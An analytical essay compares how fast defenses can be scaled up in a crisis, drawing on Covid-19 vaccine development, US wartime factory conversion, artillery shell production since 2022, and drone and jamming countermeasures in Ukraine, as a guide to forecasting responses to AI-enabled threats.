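The factor of 10.9 overstates the speedup, because the normal ten years runs to a full license and the 11 months only to emergency use. It also describes only the fastest of six candidates. Novavax started in the same month and took about 30 months, a factor of 4. The fairest comparison, which counts to a full license in both cases, gives 6.2. Counting until half of adults were vaccinated gives 7.3, or somewhat more, since the normal ten years does not include vaccinating a whole country.

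Starting the clock in 1961 understates the speedup, because ordinary vaccines also rest on decades of basic science that the ten-year figure leaves out, and mRNA research served many purposes besides this vaccine. The 1.4 speedup is more informative. Counting from when the government started paying Moderna to develop its platform, the vaccine arrived only a little faster than a normal one, even with a pandemic and billions of dollars at the end. This figure still attributes all of the platform's development time to the Covid-19 vaccine, though other vaccines can now use the platform.

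So the factor of six or seven applies to threats for which the platform, the target and the trial network already exist. Forecasters should expect a much smaller factor for other threats.

### Pfizer did it without federal development money

Critics who think Warp Speed gets too much credit can point to Pfizer, the first company to get authorization, which took federal money only for advance purchases of doses (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Pfizer began working with BioNTech in March 2020, two months before the program existed. Under its July agreement, the government would pay $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it.

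Defenders of the program reply that a guaranteed buyer is valuable support, because a company that knows it can sell 100 million doses can safely build production lines for them. Pfizer also got priority ratings for its supplies, and BioNTech received €375 million from the German government.

The reply is good but incomplete. Pfizer signed in late July, days before its large trial started, so the agreement cannot explain the vaccine's design or early trials. Any effective vaccine would probably also have found buyers in 2020 without an advance contract. The guarantee probably mattered most for how many doses Pfizer was willing to make before it knew the trial's result.

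Unlike Pfizer, Moderna had no product sales, so the government gave it $430 million in April for trials and other development, then paid it in stages to produce doses before authorization. Without that money, Moderna would probably have moved more slowly or needed a large partner. Federal funding seems to have mattered less for getting the United States a fast vaccine than for getting it a second one a week later. Since Pfizer and Moderna together supplied nearly all the doses that Americans received in the first months, the second vaccine roughly doubled the early supply.

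The Pfizer case weakens the claim that a government program caused the speed more than it weakens the claim that a visible threat did. Pfizer hurried and Congress spent the money because everyone could see that billions of people would want a vaccine. Patching a water utility's control systems has no comparable market, so private companies may not rush to do it at their own expense.

### A virus without a known target

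The search for an HIV vaccine shows how much the Covid-19 vaccine effort depended on having a target. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, and in 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later, no HIV vaccine has been licensed. A large trial in Thailand found about 31% protection in 2009, too little to use, and later trials did worse.

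HIV research has also had a great deal of money and attention, so these don't explain why Covid-19 has a vaccine and HIV does not. Most people who catch Covid-19 recover, so researchers knew that the immune system could beat the virus and that a vaccine might teach it to do so. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV on its own. The virus mutates quickly, inserts its genes into the cells it infects, and has a coat of sugars that shields its surface protein. Researchers know which protein antibodies should attack, but they have not found a vaccine that reliably produces the right antibodies.

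Janssen came close to a controlled experiment by using the same viral vector for its Covid-19 vaccine and for an HIV vaccine. The Covid-19 vaccine received authorization in 13 months. The HIV vaccine failed in one large trial in 2021, and Janssen stopped another in January 2023 because the vaccine did not work.

Warp Speed's methods would have done little for HIV in 2020. Overlapping trials and early production save time only after someone has a promising candidate. Funding many candidates at once helps only if each has a reasonable chance of working. If each of Scherer's ten approaches had a 2% chance of working instead of 20%, the chance that at least one would work would be only 18%.

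Most pathogens fall somewhere between these extremes. Developers failed for decades to make a vaccine for respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infections in babies and older people, after a trial in the 1960s made some children sicker. In 2013, NIH scientists found how to hold the virus's key protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, and the first vaccines were approved in 2023. Emergency funding could probably have shortened those last ten years considerably, but it is much less clear that it could have produced the 2013 discovery on demand. The response to an engineered pathogen built from a well-studied family of viruses might be as fast as the one in 2020, but if the pathogen evades the immune system as HIV does, there may be no workable vaccine to speed up.

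## Converting industry to war production, 1940–45 and since 2022

Unlike vaccine developers, the American factories that armed the Allies in the Second World War mostly did not have to find out whether their products worked, because engineers already had working designs for freighters, bombers and shells. The country was short of shipyards, assembly plants, machine tools and steel. Manufacturers likewise know how to make many defenses against AI-enabled harm, such as respirators, air filters and replacement computers for hospitals, so the question is how quickly they could make far more of them.

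### How the United States converted its factories

Foreign governments placed the first large orders. In mid-1938, Britain ordered 200 patrol bombers from Lockheed and France ordered 100 fighters from Curtiss. Both countries later helped pay for new aircraft plants. In May 1940, as German armies broke through in France, President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military planes. Ilzetzki (2023) recounts in *Learning by Necessity* that two prominent economists, Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, thought the country lacked the capacity to build that many. Over the following months, Congress approved more than $10 billion for defense, several times the previous year's military budget.

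Companies feared owning useless factories after the war, so the government took on much of the risk, as it later did for vaccine makers. Its Defense Plant Corporation, which opened in August 1940, built plants and leased them to private firms. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) estimates that government-owned plant and equipment added about 8% to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and about 50% in 1944.

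Most of the compulsion came after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Until then the government rationed little except machine tools, the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts. In February 1942, the War Production Board, which ran industrial mobilization, stopped civilian car production. Carmakers built more than three million cars in 1941 and 139 in 1943. The ban freed factories, workers and steel at once.

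Steel was hard to manage because military buyers gave so many orders top-priority ratings that the ratings stopped being useful. In late 1942, the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency a fixed tonnage of steel, copper and aluminum to share among its contractors. Machine-tool makers meanwhile raised their yearly output from about $200 million in 1939 to about $1.3 billion in 1942. Their sales then began to fall, while aircraft output kept rising for more than a year, because factories needed the tools before they could make anything else.

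| Year | Military aircraft built | Merchant ships delivered (million deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | about 6,000 | about 0.6 |
| 1941 | about 19,400 | about 1.1 |
| 1942 | about 47,800 | about 8.1 |
| 1943 | about 85,900 | about 19.2 |
| 1944 | about 96,300 | about 16.3 |

Aircraft output peaked in March 1944 at about 9,100 planes, roughly eighteen times the monthly average for 1940. Merchant shipbuilding peaked in December 1943, and some of its fall in 1944 came from a switch to faster and more complicated ships.

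Field calculates that by Pearl Harbor, US factories had finished only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 planes they would build between 1940 and the end of the war, and the government had spent barely 5% of its eventual defense spending. By then the country had gained mostly plants, tools and orders.

### Liberty ships

In September 1940, a British mission came to the United States with plans for a freighter and authority to order sixty, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. The Liberty ship was derived from those plans. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 of the standard version, the longest production run of any single ship design.

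A shipyard's output depended mainly on its number of *ways*, the berths where workers assemble a hull, and on how long each ship occupied one. The Liberty yards built large sections of each ship inland and lifted them onto the way with cranes. This shortened each ship's time on the way, because welders could prepare its sections while the previous hull was still there.

Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, compiled the building times at the four largest yards from government records.

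| Yard | First ship (days) | Last ship (days) | Fastest ship (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 7 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 28 |
| Oregon, Portland | 253 | 25 | 20 |

The seven-day ship was a publicity stunt, and the next fastest at that yard took 25 days. Even excluding that ship, the yards cut building times by a factor of six to ten between the first ship and the last. Labor per ship also fell, at Calship from 1.7 million hours on its first Liberty ship to 475,000 on its last.

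Economists long treated Liberty ships as the best evidence of learning by doing, the effect behind Wright's law. Thompson found that the yards' equipment changed substantially and that the ships were not all the same, contrary to what earlier studies had assumed. The two authorizations that founded Calship covered only about a third of the government's eventual investment there. In January 1942, after the yard had laid nineteen keels, officials approved more prefabrication buildings and automatic welding equipment, and bigger cranes followed that summer. The yard also laid its first keel while much of the site was still under construction, which made the early ships unusually slow to build. Thompson estimated that poor productivity on the first dozen or so ships could explain perhaps half of the later improvement.

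Quality also fell. More than a tenth of Liberty ships developed fractures, and a few broke apart. Ships from yards that worked faster were more likely to crack. Thompson links the cracks to poor supervision and bonuses for fast welding, although later investigators also blamed steel that turned brittle in cold water.

In the 1997 working paper, Thompson concluded that learning explained almost none of the productivity gains after accounting for equipment, quality and how intensively the yard ran. The published article, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), reports only that including the equipment data substantially changes estimates of learning, and that part of the measured productivity gain came at the expense of quality. This weaker claim is safer because most of the evidence on equipment comes from one yard.

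This matters for planning because a government can buy equipment in advance, but workers gain experience only by building ships. Calship's first three orders were for 31, 24 and 109 ships, and more followed. Thompson shows that the big additions to its equipment came after unplanned increases in the program. A larger first order would probably have brought the cranes sooner. So part of the delay that looked like a learning curve came from the time the government took to decide how many ships it wanted.

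### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, is the clearest example of the delay between starting a factory and reaching full output. Ford agreed to build the B-24, a heavy bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had first flown in 1939. The government paid for the plant, and Ford promised a bomber every hour.

Workers broke ground on Ford's bomber plant in April 1941. The first complete Ford-built bomber came off the line 17 months later, in September 1942. By the end of that year, the plant had finished fewer than 60 planes, and people were calling it "Will It Run." It reached roughly the promised rate, more than 400 planes a month, only in the spring of 1944, about 36 months after groundbreaking and more than two years after Pearl Harbor.

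Ford knew more about mass production than almost any other company, and some of the delay came from that experience. It cut expensive steel dies, the molds that stamp out parts, as it would for a car model that stays the same for a year. But the Army kept changing the B-24 in response to combat, and each change could make finished dies useless. The plant was also in farmland with too little housing nearby, so workers had long commutes and many quit.

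Ilzetzki describes how the Army and the War Production Board dealt with design changes by agreeing to buy standardized aircraft and alter them afterward at separate modification centers. This let assembly lines run without stopping, but each finished plane needed extra work. A similar compromise might suit emergency medical equipment, if hospitals could accept a standard model and adapt it later.

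Meanwhile, Consolidated and other companies went on building B-24s elsewhere. The Air Forces would have been badly short of heavy bombers in 1943 if they had relied on Willow Run alone.

### Whether the surge made factories more productive

Supporters of the mobilization argument often assume that urgent demand makes people find better ways of working. The economists Ethan Ilzetzki of the London School of Economics and Alexander Field of Santa Clara University disagree about how far this happened in the 1940s. Both measure it by *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to the combined input of labor and capital. It rises when a factory gets more from the same workers and machines.

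Ilzetzki studied monthly records for 61 aircraft plants building 83 models. The military gave orders to the plants it expected to perform well, so orders and productivity would rise together even if neither caused the other. To avoid this problem, he used national demand for broad types of aircraft. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, every bomber line received more orders for reasons that had little to do with how well its plant performed. On this measure, productivity in the average plant rose by about a third of a percent for each extra percent of demand.

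In the year after an increase in demand, productivity grew 60% to 100% faster in plants already running near their limits than in others. Managers at these plants replaced assembly done almost by hand with production lines, sent work to outside suppliers and did more to keep workers from leaving. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity."

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that productivity across manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. He attributes this to the sudden change in what factories made, the hoarding and stoppages that came with shortages, and the loss of raw materials to enemy action. Productivity had grown by about 3% a year from 1929 to 1941, but it fell by 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948, by which time factories had gone back to civilian goods.

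Both results can be true, because a production line may improve every month while the sector becomes less efficient each time factories switch products. Field illustrates this with bombers. Factories got steadily better at making the B-24, then stopped, replaced their tools and started on the larger B-29 at a much higher unit cost, which then began to fall. Measuring progress within either production run leaves out the cost of the switch.

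Economists still disagree about whether the war made manufacturing as a whole more efficient. The answer depends partly on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth, and bombers had no market price because only the government bought them. Field avoids most of this problem by comparing 1941 with 1948, but because his comparison skips the war years, it is better evidence of the war's lasting effects than of output during it. I would trust Ilzetzki's result for plants already making a product and Field's for the cost of converting to a new one.

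Losses during conversion are the bigger concern for deployment times. The United States got its bombers quickly by accepting waste, which made sense in a war for survival. Field also finds that most of what workers learned applied to only one product. A country that has recently raised its output of shells would therefore be less prepared to make ventilators than one might hope.

### Artillery shells since 2022

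Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States has tried to expand production of 155 mm shells, the standard howitzer ammunition of NATO armies. It was making about 14,000 a month before the invasion, and the Army set a goal of 100,000 a month by October 2025.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026) found that output had reached only 36,000 rounds a month by March 2026, according to Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026). ("DoW" stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) An Army representative said the figure was still current in July, according to the Polish outlet Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. In February, an official had given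 Congress a figure of 56,000, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The two numbers may count different things, such as capacity and finished rounds, but both are far below the goal.

Steel bodies are the bottleneck in making artillery shells. One factory forges and machines them, and another fills them with explosive. The Army spent $469 million on a plant in Mesquite, Texas, which opened in 2024 with three lines meant to produce 30,000 bodies a month, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). By March 2026, the plant had not produced any bodies that met the contract's specifications. To save time, the contractor, General Dynamics, had bought equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the newer M795. Army officials knew the equipment was unproven on American specifications and accepted the risk.

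Accepting that kind of risk is reasonable in a hurry, and vaccine makers took a similar risk when they built factories before their trials ended. But Warp Speed backed six vaccines, while the Army had no second new plant that could replace Mesquite. Some officials also objected that the Army had awarded the contract without competition. The War Zone quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the Army cannot reach 100,000 shells a month without Mesquite's 30,000 bodies. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that General Dynamics will now finish the plant with its own money. Portal Obronny describes a revised plan in which Mesquite would make 20,000 bodies a month and other American and Canadian suppliers another 9,000, probably not until the end of 2028.

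European results are mixed. The German company Rheinmetall built a shell plant at Unterlüß in 15 months and opened it in August 2025. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* says the company expects the plant to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and 350,000 a year from 2027. If that happens, Rheinmetall will have taken about three years from the start of construction to full output, close to Ford's time at Willow Run. France has doubled its output from 30,000 shells a year in 2022 to 60,000 and wants to reach 150,000 in 2029. But La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the only French company that can forge the shell bodies entered receivership in October 2026.

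### Why the 1940s went faster

**Idle capacity.** The American economy still had many unemployed workers and half-used factories in 1940, and the 1942 ban on making civilian cars freed an entire industry. Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, argues that the 1930s, despite the Depression, were the most technologically progressive decade of the century and left the economy able to produce far more in 1941 than in 1929. In contrast, Harrison (2026), in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, describes how the Pentagon pushed defense companies to merge in the 1990s because half-full factories looked wasteful, although those factories were also the country's surge capacity.

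**Machine tools.** In the 1940s, the government put tools for war plants ahead of civilian orders, and toolmakers multiplied their output. Since 2022, the Army has bought equipment for particular plants, but toolmaking has not expanded comparably. Gun barrel production has the same weakness, and worn-out barrels might have become the next limit had the Mesquite plant worked. The Army makes howitzer barrels at only one plant, the Watervliet Arsenal in New York. According to a 2024 budget document, Ukraine's use of a single type of howitzer created demand for more than 30 barrels a month. In October 2026, the Army was asking companies whether they could make up to 10 a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

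**Explosives.** The Army built dozens of explosives and shell-filling plants in the early 1940s, and it still fills shells at one of them, in Iowa. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and came to depend on imports, mainly from Poland. The Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky only in late 2024 and planned for production in 2028. In August 2025, three and a half years after Russia invaded Ukraine, it awarded a $635 million contract for a new shell-filling complex in Iowa (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*). The Army let the builder start before they had agreed on final terms, but most of the delay had already happened.

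A company will not build a factory for an order that may end next year. The Pentagon long bought munitions one year at a time. It switched to seven-year deals for some missiles only in 2026, after the war with Iran had used up much of its stock. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* reports that the deals should raise capacity for one type of Patriot interceptor from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. For now, the deals are paying for capacity that is still being built, and solid rocket motors are the biggest constraint.

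Military production was a much higher political priority in the Second World War than it has been since 2022. Harrison puts American defense spending at 43% of GDP at its wartime peak, compared with around 3% in recent years. The United States was itself at war in 1942, whereas in 2022 it was supplying Ukraine, and no official proposed halting car production to make shells. Western governments clearly saw the threat but did not treat it as a reason to reorganize their economies.

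These explanations overlap, and nobody knows how much each contributed. Political priority probably matters most, because a government that treats a threat as existential can sign long contracts and take over tools and factories. But political priority could not have created idle factories. Modern products also depend on more specialized suppliers than a Liberty ship did, so a wartime government today might move more slowly than Roosevelt's.

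The First World War shows that giving a war effort priority may not produce enough weapons in time without preparation. The United States declared war in April 1917 and conscripted men at once, but Harrison notes that American factories made only 10% of the artillery and tanks and 20% of the aircraft that US forces used. The war ended 19 months later, before most of the planned production had arrived.

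### From first order to peak output

How fast the 1940s mobilization looks depends on which event starts the clock.

| Product | Start | Peak or latest output | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | First British and French orders, mid-1938 | Peak, March 1944 | about 69 |
| Military aircraft | Roosevelt's request, May 1940 | Peak, March 1944 | 46 |
| Military aircraft | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | Peak, March 1944 | 27 |
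| Merchant ships | British mission, September 1940 | Peak, December 1943 | 39 |
| B-24s at Willow Run | Groundbreaking, April 1941 | Full rate, spring 1944 | about 36 |
| American 155 mm shells | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | 36% of goal, March 2026 | 49 |

Counting only the 27 months after Pearl Harbor makes mobilization look fastest, but it leaves out three and a half years of earlier orders and factory building. The Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* dates the start of the American buildup even earlier, to 1934. The shell program has already run longer than the time from Roosevelt's request to peak aircraft output, and on the revised plan it would take nearly seven years to come close to its goal. These times do not give a clear measure of how much faster production grows in a crisis, because no one raises production eighteenfold in peacetime and there is no normal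 time for comparison.

For a defense that needs new factories, reaching full output in about three years is therefore a good result, achieved with a known design and a government willing to pay almost anything. If officials decided to mobilize on the day of the first clear sign, and restrictions on AI delayed the threat by eight months, the defense would reach full output in time only with at least 28 months of warning. Some protection would come earlier. Willow Run delivered its first bomber after 17 months, and Calship delivered its first ship about 13 months after work on the yard began, but those early deliveries were a tiny share of what the country needed.

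Production is much easier to expand when an existing factory can already make the product. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, 3M kept spare production lines for respirators. When Covid-19 arrived, it doubled its worldwide output to about 100 million a month in roughly two months. Ukraine's drone makers also avoided much of the wait for new plants because they could buy many of their parts from commercial suppliers. At Mesquite, the Army had a building, a large budget and an urgent need, but no proven production process.

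## Drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine

Ukraine's drone makers started quickly, but Russian engineers kept taking apart their new drones to look for ways to stop them. Ukrainian engineers did the same with Russian drones. The *countermeasure cycle* is the time an opponent takes to make a new weapon or defense less effective. If it is short, a defense that is deployed quickly may also stop working quickly.

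### How the drones and jammers work

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that carries a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot steers it into its target while watching the camera's picture through goggles. Drones of all kinds cause about 80% of battlefield casualties, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on interviews with 38 soldiers, officials and engineers.

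An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one to carry the pilot's commands to the drone and one to carry video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequency of one of these links, which drowns out the signal if the noise is stronger at the receiver. A drone close to its target is far from its pilot and often near an enemy jammer, so even a jammer small enough to carry into a trench can cut it off.

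Other weapons navigate by satellite. A GPS receiver calculates its position from time signals sent by several satellites. These signals are faint when they reach the ground, so an enemy can drown them out with radio noise. An enemy can also *spoof* them by sending false time signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. *Electronic warfare* covers all these ways of fighting over radio signals.

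### Radio links

In 2023, FPV drones mostly used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 MHz, and Russian jammers brought down large numbers of them. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026) describes how, in spring 2024, small teams of Ukrainian programmers distributed modified versions of open-source drone software that soldiers could load onto the civilian radio parts they already had. The new software encrypted the control link and let it change frequency. The jammers stopped bringing down Ukrainian drones, and Russian units switched to jamming the video link.

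Ukrainian makers then moved to digital video that hops between frequencies. They also hid some video signals among satellite signals at 10 to 12 GHz, and flew relay drones that kept pilots' ground stations away from the jamming. Schwennesen and colleagues say that video jamming is still a problem. Control links spread across frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 MHz. Covering that range takes far more jammers, and Molloy reports persistent gaps in coverage along the front.

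Some drones can now finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. One example is the TFL-1, a Ukrainian system that can continue toward a target a human has already chosen, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*.

Russia had a chance to make the software change first. A Russian developer saw the need for encrypted radio links in 2023 and built one, but procurement officials mocked it, and the army kept flying mass-produced drones with poorly configured civilian radios. Russian engineers have since recovered the Ukrainian software and are trying to use it themselves.

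### Satellite-guided shells and bombs

Excalibur is an American 155 mm shell that steers itself to a target using GPS. According to Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than half of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but less than 10% did some months later. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reports that Ukrainian crews fired nearly 3,000 of the shells between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August. Crews therefore went from needing about two shells per hit to about seventeen.

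*Too Critical to Fail*, Patt's written testimony to Congress, gives a faster decline for Excalibur, from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The Ukrainian figures are probably more reliable because they come from direct observation of where shells landed. But crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and observers did not see where many of those landed. Kyiv Post adds that errors in a target's coordinates or height could also cause misses, and that crews may have skipped some of the steps needed to program the shells. Guided shells that do not use GPS also became less accurate, and nobody has explained why. Jamming was probably the main cause of Excalibur's decline, but these data can't show how much of it jamming caused.

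Ukraine's air force had a similar experience with JDAMs, kits that turn ordinary bombs into GPS-guided ones. The bombs arrived in February 2023, and Russian jamming reduced their accuracy within weeks. The manufacturer supplied an improved version in May, but Russian jamming largely overcame the upgrade in about two months, and by July the hit rate had dropped to its lowest point. The upgrade was still worthwhile, since more than 60% of the bombs hit over much of that year.

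### Fiber-optic control

Engineers can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a cable instead of by radio. On 7 March 2024, the Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov reported that Russian FPV drones were unwinding a thin optical fiber behind them and receiving commands through it. Ukrainian engineers reproduced the design a week later, according to Molloy.

But that week was only the time it took to copy the idea. An engineer told Molloy that his Ukrainian company had built a fiber-optic drone in 2022, when a 500-meter spool cost $1,000. Ukrainian companies later bought spools from China, as Russian ones did, and production of the fiber grew from nothing only in 2024 and 2025. So soldiers waited a year or more for large numbers of the drones. By January 2026, both armies' fiber-optic drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometers.

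Soldiers shoot down fiber-optic drones with shotguns, and in wooded areas the pilots have to fly slowly to keep the fiber from catching on trees. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, writes in an article for the Lowy Institute that Ukrainian teams then began hunting these drones with sensors and interceptor drones. According to Ryan, Russian units studied videos of the interceptors on social media, then flew higher, repainted their drones to make them harder to spot, and learned to dodge. Russia's larger industry quickly spread these changes.

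### Shaheds and interceptor drones

In 2022, Russia began using the Iranian-designed Shahed, a slow drone that flies into its target like a cruise missile. A Shahed costs about $35,000, while an air-defense missile costs from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, so Ukraine could not keep using these missiles to shoot Shaheds down.

Around 2023, a Ukrainian drone instructor suggested using small drones to hit enemy drones in midair, but the soldiers he told thought it was impossible. A Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone this way in February 2024. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, at $1,000 to $5,000 each. By early 2026, it was supplying about 1,500 a day, more than five times the 2025 average. Even this cheap and simple weapon took two to three years to go from first proposal to mass use.

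Molloy reports that Ukraine's defenses, which include guns, jammers, aircraft and missiles, stopped 92% of Shahed-type drones in May 2026. Russia has responded by building more drones. Its factories now make over 6,000 one-way attack drones a month, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably*. If Russia launched 6,000 in a month and Ukraine stopped 92% of them, about 480 would get through.

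Russia has also made its Shahed drones faster. A spokesperson for Skyfall, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Breaking Defense that interceptor drones are too slow to deal with the new jet-powered Shaheds.

### Fog and Starlink

In the autumn of 2025, most Ukrainian drones still had daylight cameras, which cannot see through thick fog. Russian commanders waited for fog before sending armored vehicles forward, and broke through at the city of Pokrovsk in early November. Ukrainian units then fitted many more drones with thermal cameras, which detect heat. CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits the cameras with stopping the advance. Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to about four at the end of the month. The timing fits CEPA's explanation, but heavy Russian losses that month and changes in the weather could also explain part of the decline.

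Russian developers started attaching Starlink satellite terminals to drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes terminals appearing on cheap Molniya drones in November and December and spreading quickly in January. The satellite link resisted jamming, so pilots could steer drones into moving trucks up to 100 kilometers behind the front.

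On 1 February 2026, SpaceX, which runs Starlink, restricted terminals in Ukraine at the Ukrainian government's request. The next day the government ruled that only terminals it had registered could work in the country, and by 5 February its defense minister said the terminals Russian forces were using had been cut off. Ukrainian officers on the southern front reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV strikes. These reports come from one side, but they are consistent with the fact that Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, stopped saying where its published strikes had taken place.

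Blocking Russian forces' Starlink terminals took days, but by then Russian units had been using them on drones for about three months. Russian forces then turned to glide bombs and to mesh networks, in which drones relay the signal to one another. The Institute for the Study of War thought Russia would need at least six months to recreate some of the capabilities Starlink had given it, and a Ukrainian drone commander also guessed about six months.

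### Estimates of the countermeasure cycle

Published estimates range from a few days to six months, partly because they describe different things. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) has the most specific figures for Russia, but it is unsigned and its evidence is thin.

| Estimate | What it describes | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks to 3 months | New drones and new defenses on both sides | Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the think tank CNA, who surveyed the technology in summer 2025 (CEPA) |
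| A few months, sometimes a few weeks | Adaptation and countermeasures on both sides | The war correspondent David Kirichenko's judgment (CEPA) |
| About 2 weeks | How long a new weapon stays at its peak | Testimony to Congress (Patt) |
| About 3 months | How long a radio lasts before it needs reprogramming or replacing | Testimony to Congress (Patt) |
| 6 months on average | Ukraine's loop from battlefield feedback to a better design | Field visits and earlier research (Schwennesen and colleagues) |
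| 4 to 6 weeks | Major changes to Ukrainian long-range drones | Interview study (Molloy) |
| 3 to 6 months | How far Russia lags behind Ukrainian innovations | Unsigned analysis (Defense.info) |
| 2 or 3 days, down from a month or more in early 2023 | Russia's fastest responses | Unsigned analysis (Defense.info) |

Defense.info's two figures are consistent only if the short one refers to small fixes, such as a change of frequency, and the long one to whole new systems. All of these figures are judgments by people who follow the war closely, not calculations from records of innovations and the dates the enemy countered them.

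Most of the dated cases in this section lasted longer than Bendett's minimum of two weeks. JDAMs lost accuracy within weeks, the fog tactic worked for about two months, and Starlink drones operated for about three. Excalibur may have taken seven months to reach its low point. Small software fixes rarely make the news, so a list of well-known cases will overstate the length of the typical cycle. Bendett's range is therefore a reasonable guide for radios and software. New hardware can take longer to counter, because someone has to manufacture the countermeasure.

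### How many drones Ukraine makes

Ukraine's own figures come from ministers, officials and press releases. *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (Euromaidan Press) gives yearly totals and a deputy defense minister's plan for 2026. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports a higher rate that President Zelensky claimed in July. The outside estimates come from OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, from Molloy, and from Horowitz and colleagues.

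| Year | Official and press figures | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | about 5,000 (Molloy) |
| 2023 | 800,000 | |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 2.2 million (OSW) |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | about 4 million (Horowitz and colleagues); over 4.5 million expected (OSW) |
| 2026 | 7 million planned; a rate of 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million | 5 to 6 million (Horowitz and colleagues) |

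The outside estimates may not be fully independent. OSW's figure for 2024 matches the Ukrainian one, and few outsiders could count drones in hundreds of workshops. Sources also disagree about what they count. OSW expected FPV drones to account for just over 2 million of its 2025 total. Molloy gives 4.5 million for FPV drones alone, and Ukraine's defense minister claimed 3 million.

The 2026 figures mix plans, capacity and output. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) claimed capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones a year, which is not a forecast of output. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes deliveries rather than production, and these were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. If that ratio applied to all 4 million drones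 made in 2025, Ukraine would make nearly 15 million this year, so it probably covers only what the ministry's procurement agency buys. The outside estimate of 5 to 6 million is the safest for 2026, though it dates from the middle of the year and could be too low.

By the lower figures, output grew 440-fold, from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 2.2 million in 2024. The drone makers were quicker than Willow Run, but they still took years to supply an army.

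In the first year of the war, nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese parts. Horowitz and colleagues say the share had fallen to around 38% by 2025. But Molloy reports almost total dependence on China for magnets, motors, microelectronics and processors, even though some manufacturers now make at least 80% of their components in Ukraine. Both accounts can be true if a drone with a Ukrainian frame and a Ukrainian-built motor still has Chinese magnets inside. A supplier that stopped selling magnets could then delay production of drones that official figures describe as Ukrainian.

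### What made Ukraine fast

Commercial parts saved the most time. One soldier told Molloy that an off-the-shelf Mavic, a Chinese camera drone, flies 3 kilometers, but that with better antennas and signal boosters his unit could send it 15 kilometers out and back. Chinese companies had already spent years developing cheap motors, cameras and radios for hobbyists. Ukraine did not have to do or pay for that work, but Russia could buy the same parts.

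Soldiers and engineers also work closely together. Schwennesen and colleagues visited a military unit's own drone workshop, where technicians turned reports from the front into design changes. Operators and developers trade advice in closed chat groups. Patt told Congress that units with their own programmers were about 50% effective, against barely 20% for units that waited for companies to make changes. Some of that gap may exist because better units attracted the programmers.

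Units lose little money when a weapon that costs a few hundred dollars fails, and they drop designs that do not work. Soldiers at Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that the American Switchblade, a small exploding drone, was "not up to the job." William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that troops fighting for their lives try a weapon three times and then throw it aside. Drone companies also took losses, which OSW puts at more than 2 billion hryvnias for the sector as a whole in the first year of the invasion.

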